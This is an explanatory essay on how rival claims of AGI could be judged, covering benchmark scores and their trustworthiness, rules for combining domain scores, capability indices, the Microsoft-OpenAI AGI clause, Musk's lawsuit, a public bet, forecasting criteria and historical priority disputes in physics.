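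A shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, at least in its accuracy score. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks John may be prejudiced or may just reason badly.

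None of this proves that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model. Some of the 53 models were over a thousand times larger than others, and a much stronger model tends to rank higher on everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. Pupils who are good at chemistry are often good at history too, even though the subjects are different. But a claimant who cites high scores on five reasoning tests and five knowledge tests may have far fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence.

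### Which scores deserve more trust?

The cases above support a rough order, from the least trustworthy to the most:

1. **A developer's own figure, without details.** The developer may have chosen the best of many runs, and nobody can look for cheating.
2. **A developer's figure on public tasks, with the settings and full records of the runs.** Outsiders can repeat the test and read what the model did, but it may have trained on the answers.
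3. **An independent tester's figure on tasks the developer has.** The developer doesn't control the scoring, but it could have prepared for the questions.
4. **An independent tester's figure on semi-private tasks.** Preparation is much harder, at least until the developer's servers have received the tasks.
5. **An independent rerun on new tasks that the developer has never seen, with a promise to publish whatever the result is.** Neither memorised answers nor selective reporting can easily explain a high score.

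The order is only a guide. OpenAI published the audits of both coding benchmarks, including evidence against its own model, and those findings are more useful than many independent scores.

Even an independent tester may depend on the developer. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR understood this approval as a check for confidential material and reports that none of its conclusions changed as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. METR also relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI when it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

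Fewer people have checked new tasks than old ones, and FrontierMath contained errors even though experts had vetted it. A precise score requires many tasks, which are expensive to write. Once a tester has sent the tasks to a company's servers, they are no longer unseen, so the tester needs another set to test that company's next model properly. If that model scores higher, the tester has to work out whether it is better or the new tasks are easier.

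## Can many results be combined into one verdict?

No single test covers most cognitive tasks, so a claimant would have to combine many scores, even if all of them were reliable. The rule for combining them can decide which system ranks higher. For example, if system A scores 90 in eight domains and 0 in the other two, while system B scores 70 in all ten, A ranks higher by average score (72 to 70) and B ranks higher by lowest score (70 to 0).

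| Rule | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 72 | 70 |
| Median | 90 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 70 |
| Minimum | 0 | 70 |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes it zero. Scores that are low but above zero reduce it less. If A scored just 26 in each of its two weak domains, it would rank above B by this rule too.

The winner also depends on the weights. With equal weights, A's two zeros count for 20% of the average. If they counted for 23%, A would average 69.3 and lose.

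An average is appropriate when strengths can make up for weaknesses. A decathlete can win gold with a poor pole vault, but a learner driver who runs a red light fails her test however well she parks. A has a good case if AGI means matching people at most cognitive tasks, since it does very well in eight of the ten domains, but its zeros in the other two rule it out if AGI means matching people at all of them.

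### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and 32 colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. It scores systems against this definition from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies nearly all major IQ tests that psychologists give to individuals. Researchers built the theory by factor analysis, giving many people many different tests and looking at which scores rose and fell together. If people who remember lists of digits well also tend to remember lists of words well, the analysis groups the two skills under one ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning with unfamiliar material below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities below those. *A minimal dynamical model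 of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in a list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also worked on the definition. The team set aside six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, and derived ten domains from the rest.

Each domain is worth ten points. The table gives a typical task for each, with the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

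| Domain | Typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities when only some have direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
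| Long-term memory storage | Say what yesterday's conversation was about | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

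Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A new employee learns more about a company over the first week, but these models needed the context again in every conversation. Developers work around this by giving a model a very long record to read or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for the missing ability.

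These scores don't show how the systems behind the 2026 claims would do. But there are some signs that the gap in memory persisted after GPT-5. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that results on EBR-bench, a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. In September, Forrester's analysts noticed that Astra lost what it had learned when a run ended.

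A score of 100% is also harder to reach than "a well-educated adult" suggests. The team explains that this score represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not someone with a college degree. One sample question is about the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, and another involves an integral. Many graduates who left school 20 years ago would presumably lose points on both.

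The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and people can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers, but two graders may give the same system different totals.

Each of the ten domains is worth at most ten points, so a system reaches 100% only with full marks in every domain. This is true whether the overall score is the average, the geometric mean or the minimum of the domain scores. The choice of rule therefore can't affect whether a system counts as AGI by this definition, but it can greatly affect any claim about how close a system is.

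### A penalty for uneven abilities

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the average makes uneven systems look closer to AGI than they are. His alternative starts from a formula that includes the average, the geometric mean and the minimum as special cases:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n domains, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Fourati doesn't pick one value. He averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1:

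Coherence score = ½ × ∫ AGI(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

System B scores 70 at every value of p, so its coherence score is 70. System A scores higher only when p is above about 0.89, and its coherence score is about 25.

Fourati applied the formula to the two OpenAI models, using a total of 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point higher than the total in *A Definition of AGI*.

| Model | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
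| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because it scored zero for memory storage. It is 16% only because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to stop the formula from breaking down. If he had used 1% instead, the geometric mean would have been about 39% and the coherence score about 36%. The domain scores come in whole points out of ten, so a system at 0% and one at 1% would get the same score, yet that difference would raise GPT-5's coherence score by half.

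Fourati also simulated a future model identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30% in memory storage. Its average would be only three points higher, but by his formula its coherence score would rise from 24% to about 55%. He takes this as a sign that modest improvements in the weakest abilities can matter a great deal. That may be true, but the result also means that a developer could more than double a model's coherence score by adding a rudimentary memory.

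Fourati argues that his numbers are realistic because GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because the ARC-AGI-2 scores are shares of puzzles solved, while the 24% is an average over values of p. An easier set of puzzles would have raised the ARC-AGI-2 scores and removed the match without any change in GPT-5.

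His better argument is that abilities depend on each other. A system that can't remember last week's decisions will struggle to run a project, however well it reasons. But this doesn't hold for every domain. A deaf mathematician might score zero for auditory processing, and her general intelligence, measured by the geometric mean, would then be zero. Other strengths seem able to make up for a lack of hearing but not for a lack of memory. A formula that treats all ten domains alike can't reflect this difference, whatever the value of p.

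### Do human abilities fit machines?

Factor analysis shows which abilities go together in people, but they may go together differently in language models. Desai and colleagues found that tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge, which CHC theory separates, ranked models in much the same way. Other abilities are far more uneven in machines than they normally are in people. It would be very unusual for someone to have GPT-5's profile, with full marks in mathematics and no ability to form new long-term memories. This unevenness is also a problem for Fourati's argument for coherence, which rests partly on the fact that people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

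The total also depends on how the theory is divided into domains. McGrew's list treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability, but *A Definition of AGI* makes them two domains, so long-term memory counts twice. If they were one domain, scored as the average of GPT-5's two results, GPT-5's total would be 61% rather than 57%.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving each ability equal weight. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage still gets nine points for speed, and he doubts that a system unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this. They call their weights one of many reasonable choices and warn that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with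 the total.

The theory doesn't determine which abilities to include, either. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) bases another measure of generality on it but keeps only five domains. Four cognitive domains together carry half the weight, and sensory and motor ability carries the other half. A language model with full marks in every cognitive domain but no way to control a body would therefore score 50%. Under *A Definition of AGI*, it would lose no points for lacking a body. Aguilera Briones credits the psychometric definition with relying on a theory that its proponents can't rewrite, but he notes that they still decide how to adapt human tests to machines, weight the domains and combine the results.

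### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An average also requires every system to take the same tests, and most don't. Older models never took the newest benchmarks, and developers often skip old benchmarks on which their latest models would score almost perfectly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models on one scale even if they have no test in common.

The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to separate how able a person is from how hard a question is. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explains that the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the two, and that Epoch applies the idea to whole benchmarks rather than single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind the index:

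score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. With a high slope, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

In the following example both slopes are 1. Models X and Y have never taken the same test, but model Z has taken both.

| Model | Test 1 (difficulty 0) | Test 2 (difficulty 1) | Capability |
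| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z | 50% | 27% | 0 |
| X | 73% | 50% (predicted) | 1 |
| Y | 88% (predicted) | 73% | 2 |

Z's results show that test 2 is one unit harder than test 1. X and Y both scored 73%, but Y did so on the harder test, so Y's capability is one unit higher than X's. The formula also predicts what each would score on the test it didn't take.

With real data, a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

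The main assumption is that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues admit that this is "of course not the case" and say they assumed it for simplicity. The formula still works fairly well on average, accounting for about 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Its predictions are less accurate where developers have specialised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short.

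The formula also assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. But a model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice test gets about 25%, and a faulty answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Very new benchmarks are a particular problem because nearly every model scores close to zero on them, whether the test is slightly or vastly too hard. Ho and colleagues therefore think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones.

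Much of the data comes from outside sources that tested different models in different harnesses, so some apparent capability may be due to the software around the model. Epoch AI adds that developers may report only their better results. It reduces this risk by running its own tests, and it requires at least four benchmark results before scoring a model.

The scale is arbitrary, since adding 20 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable, just as 23 degrees Celsius isn't 15% hotter than 20. Differences between scores are more informative. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

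### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index uses a much simpler method. Artificial Analysis chooses a set of tests, runs the models on them and takes a weighted average. Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general).

The average depends on some choices that are easy to miss. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that carries 15% of the weight, produces ratings like those in chess, which have no maximum. To fit them into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a model rated 1,500 scores 50%. Dividing by 1,500 instead would raise that model's score to 67% and widen most leads on the test by a third.

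The tasks in AA-Briefcase belong to projects that last several weeks, but a model does each task in a separate run, without access to its own earlier work. A system that remembers nothing from one week to the next can therefore do well on the test, although it would score zero for memory storage under *A Definition of AGI*.

When Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index, the same model gets a different score. The Decoder reports that the top score was 50 on version 4.0 in January 2026, down from 73 on the previous version. Claude Opus 4.8 led version 4.0 with 61 in May, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a Chinese copy of the table. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model 56 on version 4.1 in June.

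GPT-6 Astra's score changed even more quickly:

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Main changes since the version above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.1.1 (August to September 2026) | 61 | – |
| 4.3 (September 2026) | 53 | Two new tests of professional documents and projects, a harder test of command-line work, no multiple-choice science |
| 5.0 (October 2026) | 57 | New coding and science tests, no GDPval |

Someone who plotted these scores without the version numbers would conclude that Astra got worse and then partly recovered. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5.0 to track progress over time.

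Changing the tests can also help some models more than others. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index. It also reported that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) had widened from 3 points to 12. The gap may have widened because developers of open-weight models had tuned them to public tests. Epoch has seen some evidence of such tuning, but the new tests may also require abilities that those models lack.

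Dropping GDPval probably helped GPT-6.2 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's version of that test. A model that trails by 30 points on a test with a 10% weight loses three points overall. In November, Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by that same margin. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts Claude Fable 5.2 in first place.

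### Same models, opposite rankings

Other rankings from the same weeks disagree with Artificial Analysis about which model is ahead. On version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports that SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, put Argon ahead in November, by 73.62 to 71.76. Argon scored 95.63 on very long texts and 88.97 on following precise instructions, which are two of SuperCLUE's five categories. Artificial Analysis had just removed its own test of long texts from its index.

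Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 65 to 60 on Artificial Analysis's index, but Carbon ranks higher overall on Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces Arena's general ranking for the last full week of November, in which Carbon came first with 1,527 points and Fable 5.2 eighth with 1,502. A 25-point lead means that Carbon should win about 54% of their contests. In Arena's ranking for web design and programming, Fable 5.2 came first and Carbon fourth.

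These rankings could all be right, because they combine different tasks, and Arena measures what users prefer rather than whether an answer is correct. A company that wants a model to summarise long contracts might reasonably choose Argon, while one that needs a website might choose Fable 5.2. But someone who claims a system is "the most intelligent" can usually find a ranking that supports the claim.

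### Where is AGI on the scale?

An index can show that one model did better than another on a given collection of tests, at given settings, but it can't show that a system has become AGI unless someone says which score counts as AGI and explains why. Artificial Analysis hasn't marked a human level on its index, although from June 2026 one component, its version of GDPval, set the performance of human experts at 1,000 points. A new version in September tied the scale to a DeepSeek model instead, and in October Artificial Analysis removed the test from the index.

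The ECI has no maximum and no human level, though Epoch could in principle add a human level. If a group of professionals took at least four of the benchmarks, the formula would give them a capability score like any model's. A claimant could then say that a system was ten points above the average lawyer. But a single number would probably describe people less well than it describes models. A lawyer might do badly on graduate physics questions and well on simple visual puzzles that some much stronger models fail. Her score would be in the middle, and a system could beat it by a wide margin without being able to do everything she can.

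## Who could rule on rival claims?

Someone has to decide which score on an index, if any, counts as AGI. For almost seven years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI could have forced someone to make that kind of decision, with a lot of money depending on it.

### The contract that turned on AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from that announcement onward. Microsoft could sell OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI built AGI.

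VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. The board would have applied the loosely worded definition in OpenAI's charter. It could therefore have denied Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, access to the company's most valuable system, and it is hard to see on what grounds Microsoft could have objected.

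A 2023 agreement apparently gave Microsoft more protection. The companies didn't disclose it, but The Information described it in December 2024, in a passage that Willison quotes. Under the reported terms, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. There was a maximum because OpenAI, when it set up its for-profit arm, capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to the nonprofit. Microsoft would therefore have lost its rights to the technology only once the technology could generate enough profit to pay those investors in full.

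That definition makes sense as protection for an investor, but it is an odd test of intelligence. A narrow but very popular video generator might pass it, while a system that could do everything a person can would fail if it cost more to run than it earned. The definition also refers to the "ability" to generate profits, so somebody would have had to judge a forecast of profits.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure. They announced in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2025) that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Under the published terms, the panel had no role until OpenAI made such a declaration. This table compares what depended on AGI under the October agreement with the terms that replaced it six months later.

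| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence and of cloud access to the models | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
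| OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

OpenAI stood to gain from a ruling that it had built AGI, so it made sense to give the final decision to someone else. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies didn't disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. The October statement is also inconsistent about the trigger. Exclusivity lasted until "AGI", a limit on the computing power Microsoft could use to build its own AGI from OpenAI's technology lasted until AGI was "declared", and the payments lasted until the panel had verified it. The contract presumably covered what would happen if OpenAI declared AGI and the panel disagreed, but outsiders couldn't tell what that was.

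On February 27, 2026, in another joint statement, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same". Nobody outside the companies knew whether that was still the $100 billion definition. If the panel had confirmed a claim of AGI, the public could not have known whether the experts had found a machine with human abilities or products that were likely to be profitable.

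Two months later the companies dropped the clause without settling whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's April 27 announcement described OpenAI's remaining payments as "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and mentioned neither AGI nor a panel. Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both take that phrase to mean that the clause had ended. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that OpenAI no longer had a formal duty to announce reaching AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate reason for the new talks was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud.

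Just over four months after the terms changed, Brockman said that he personally thought AGI was here. Under the old terms, OpenAI and Microsoft would have had an awkward argument about whether his statement counted as a declaration of AGI.

### Musk asks a court

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, has sought a court ruling on whether its models are AGI. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged breach of contract* (2024) reports that his first suit, in February 2024, asked a court in San Francisco to determine whether GPT-4 might qualify as AGI. HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024) quotes a later complaint, which asked for a ruling that GPT-4, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other next-generation language models "constitute AGI" and so fall outside Microsoft's licence.

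This put both sides in an unusual position. Musk contended that a rival's chatbot was AGI, and by the complaint's account OpenAI denied it.

No court decided between the rival claims. When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial on April 27, 2026, the same day Microsoft and OpenAI announced their new terms, only two legal claims remained, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to AI Law Wiki. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and kept both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, The Information reports. On May 18 the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes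 that this ended the case before the jurors could weigh its merits. Musk announced an appeal, The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports, but it would have to address the missed deadline first.

A court could in principle rule on AGI, since judges often decide what a disputed term in a contract means. But the judge would be deciding what OpenAI and Microsoft meant by the term in their licence. If they meant $100 billion in profits, the relevant evidence would be financial. Courts are also slow compared with AI development. More than two years passed between Musk's first suit and the verdict, and by then GPT-4 was several generations out of date.

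### The Marcus and Brundage bet

Two people who disagree can also choose a referee before the evidence comes in. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read new novels and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motives that go beyond the literal text.
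3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the quality the New York Times prints, without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language, or by working with a non-expert.
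7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both have pledged to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

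The bet describes the first four tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, the next two as work for experts, and the last four as the limits of the most proficient humans. A system that succeeded at all the ordinary and expert tasks but none of the last four would therefore score six and lose. Another system could win by succeeding at eight tasks, even if it could not follow films or novels. Discussing the bet in *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem doubts that most people would find the first four tasks as manageable as Marcus expects.

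All ten tasks are officially open, since the deadline is more than a year away. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of them as far as he knew, though within days he was crediting Astra with one or two. The strongest candidates are probably these:

- **Task 4.** Astra solved nearly all of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in one harness. But nothing in those games moves between turns, and "almost any new video game" would include some that require quick reactions.
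- **Task 9.** The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is surely important enough, even though mathematics has no Nobel Prize. Levent Alpöge directed the work, however, so the judges would have to decide how much human involvement is "little".
- **Task 10.** AI has helped to formalise very difficult new proofs. The agreed test is broader and requires success on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics.

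Marcus and Brundage left much to the judges, whom they must choose by mutual agreement. The judges may consult anyone and take months to reach a decision. They decide whether a task is feasible at a modest cost, for which the bet suggests $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, so a task could count even if no company had attempted it. The tasks "should not be performed by 10 completely separate systems", but some tailoring is allowed, and the judges decide how much.

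Giving judges this much discretion is much less worrying in a bet than it would be in a law, because neither side can appoint a friendly judge alone. The verdict would still bind only the two people who made the bet, and a company whose model fell short could say that it had never agreed to the tasks.

### Metaculus and its fine print

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events, and every question needs rules for deciding what happened. Two of its best-known questions ask for the date of the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI. A system has to meet all four criteria in a column.

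| "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
| --- | --- |
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | Score 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad question-and-answer benchmark |
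| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from pictures of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems on a programming benchmark at the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

The criteria are much more precise than "Pulitzer-calibre", but somebody still has to interpret them. The Loebner contest no longer takes place, so a referee must decide which newer Turing test is equivalent. Outsiders can't count the SAT exams in a company's training data. Both questions require a "unified" system rather than a collection of specialised programs. Metaculus explains that such a system could, for example, discuss its answer to an exam question or report its progress in a game. People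 could still disagree about whether a language model that calls other programs is unified.

A question can resolve in three ways. Someone may demonstrate the system directly, its developers may make a confident and credible statement that it meets the criteria, or a committee may decide by majority vote. The committee consists of the person who wrote the question and two AI experts whom that person chooses in good faith. Under the second route, a claimant's own word can be enough if the referee finds it credible. That is a reasonable way to save time on a forecasting site, but it would be a poor way to settle a dispute between competitors.

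More precise criteria can make a claim easier to judge but the verdict less interesting, as the bet and the Metaculus questions show. Under the bet, two honest panels could easily disagree about whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer, but most people would be impressed if an AI did meet that standard. Under the Metaculus question about weakly general AI, two referees would rarely disagree about whether a system had explored 24 rooms of an Atari game. But a system could do that and meet the other three criteria without convincing many people that it was AGI, which is presumably why the question's wording includes "weakly".

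### A scientific dispute that ended

Nuclear physicists once had a similar argument about who was first, and an outside body settled it. Elements with more than 100 protons don't occur in nature. Laboratories make them by firing light nuclei at heavy ones, sometimes getting only a few atoms that decay within seconds or much less. From the late 1950s, a laboratory at Berkeley in California and another at Dubna, near Moscow, claimed to have discovered many of the same elements, and a third at Darmstadt in West Germany joined them in the 1980s. Discoverers traditionally propose the name, so for years the Americans called element 104 rutherfordium and the Soviets called it kurchatovium.

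The laboratories also relied on different evidence. In 1964 Dubna reported atoms of element 104 that split spontaneously, with a half-life of about 0.3 seconds. Splitting destroys much of the information about which element the atom was, so Dubna supported its case with chemical experiments. In 1969 Berkeley reported atoms that emitted an alpha particle and turned into a known form of nobelium, element 102. An alpha particle carries away two protons, so the original atom must have had 104. Each laboratory found its own kind of evidence more convincing.

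In the mid-1980s the international unions for chemistry and for physics set up the Transfermium Working Group to review rival claims to have discovered new elements. Denys Wilkinson, a British physicist, chaired it, and none of its members came from the United States, the Soviet Union or West Germany. Under the criteria it published in 1991, a laboratory had to demonstrate "beyond reasonable doubt" the existence of a nucleus with a new number of protons that lasts at least 10^-14 seconds. That is roughly how long a nucleus takes to acquire the outer electrons it needs to have chemical properties.

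The group didn't reduce "reasonable doubt" to a checklist. It discussed how much weight different kinds of evidence deserve and said that a second laboratory should preferably reproduce a result by another method, but it allowed exceptions. It also accepted that conviction could build up over several experiments, so two laboratories could share a discovery. Its findings, published in full in 1993, divided the credit like this:

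| Element | Name today | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 101 | Mendelevium | Berkeley |
| 102 | Nobelium | Dubna |
| 103 | Lawrencium | Berkeley and Dubna |
| 104 | Rutherfordium | Berkeley and Dubna |
| 105 | Dubnium | Berkeley and Dubna |
| 106 | Seaborgium | Berkeley, with colleagues from Livermore |
| 107 | Bohrium | Darmstadt |
| 108 | Hassium | Darmstadt (main credit) |
| 109 | Meitnerium | Darmstadt |

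Darmstadt had first detected element 109 in 1982 as a single atom.

Berkeley's scientists were furious about sharing credit for element 104. They complained that the group lacked members with the right expertise, gave too much weight to Dubna's chemistry, and relied on unpublished documents to reinterpret old Soviet work. They pointed out that Dubna had changed the details of its claim several times over 20 years. The group answered the objections but did not change its conclusions. The names took longer to settle. In 1994 the chemists' union proposed a list that moved the name rutherfordium to element 106, which Berkeley wanted to name after its own Glenn Seaborg. American chemists refused to accept the list, and the union adopted today's names in 1997, 33 years after Dubna's first claim to element 104.

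Berkeley's complaints about expertise and unpublished evidence seem fair to raise with any referee, and a panel on AGI would face them too. An AI company would probably insist that the panel include someone who had built a large model, and its competitors would object to that.

The physicists had the great advantage of agreeing that an element is defined by its number of protons, and whether an atom has 104 of them doesn't depend on a committee's opinion. The working group's definition did include a fairly arbitrary minimum lifetime, but the disputed atoms lasted for milliseconds or longer, at least a hundred billion times that minimum, so no claim depended on the exact figure. Claims of AGI do depend on exactly how AGI is defined, so a working group on AGI would have to choose a definition, its most controversial decision, before it looked at any evidence.

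### Different machines, different tasks

Claims of quantum advantage, meaning that a quantum computer has done something no ordinary computer could do in a reasonable time, come closer to the problem of comparing unlike systems. In 2019 Google announced that its superconducting chip had taken 200 seconds to sample the outputs of random circuits, which it estimated would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM, a competitor, replied that the supercomputer could do it in two and a half days. In 2020 a team at the University of Science and Technology of China claimed an advantage for a machine that uses light on a different task, sampling the patterns in which photons leave a network of mirrors and beam splitters.

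Neither machine did the other's task, so nobody could rank them by running both on the same problem. Each team instead compared its machine with the best known method on an ordinary computer. This gave the two claims a common standard, but the methods for ordinary computers kept improving. By 2022 researchers had reproduced Google's task in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. Whether Google had an advantage therefore depends partly on the date, and no recognised body is responsible for deciding.

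Human performance plays the same role for AGI, and it changes much more slowly than software. Two developers could each show that their system beats people at a named task without testing the systems against each other. Both could be right, but that wouldn't settle which system was AGI.

### The experimenters' regress

A recognised referee would also need a test that people trust. The sociologist Harry Collins described a difficulty with this in *Changing Order* (1985), using a dispute over gravitational waves. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium cylinders, which were supposed to vibrate very slightly when a wave passed through. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing, but Weber could reply that their detectors were not good enough. To judge a detector, they needed to know whether it registered waves when waves were present,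 but they needed a good detector to know whether waves were present. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

He contrasted it with scientists' attempts to copy a new laser. They had trouble too, but there was no circle, because everyone knew that a laser worked if its beam made concrete smoke.

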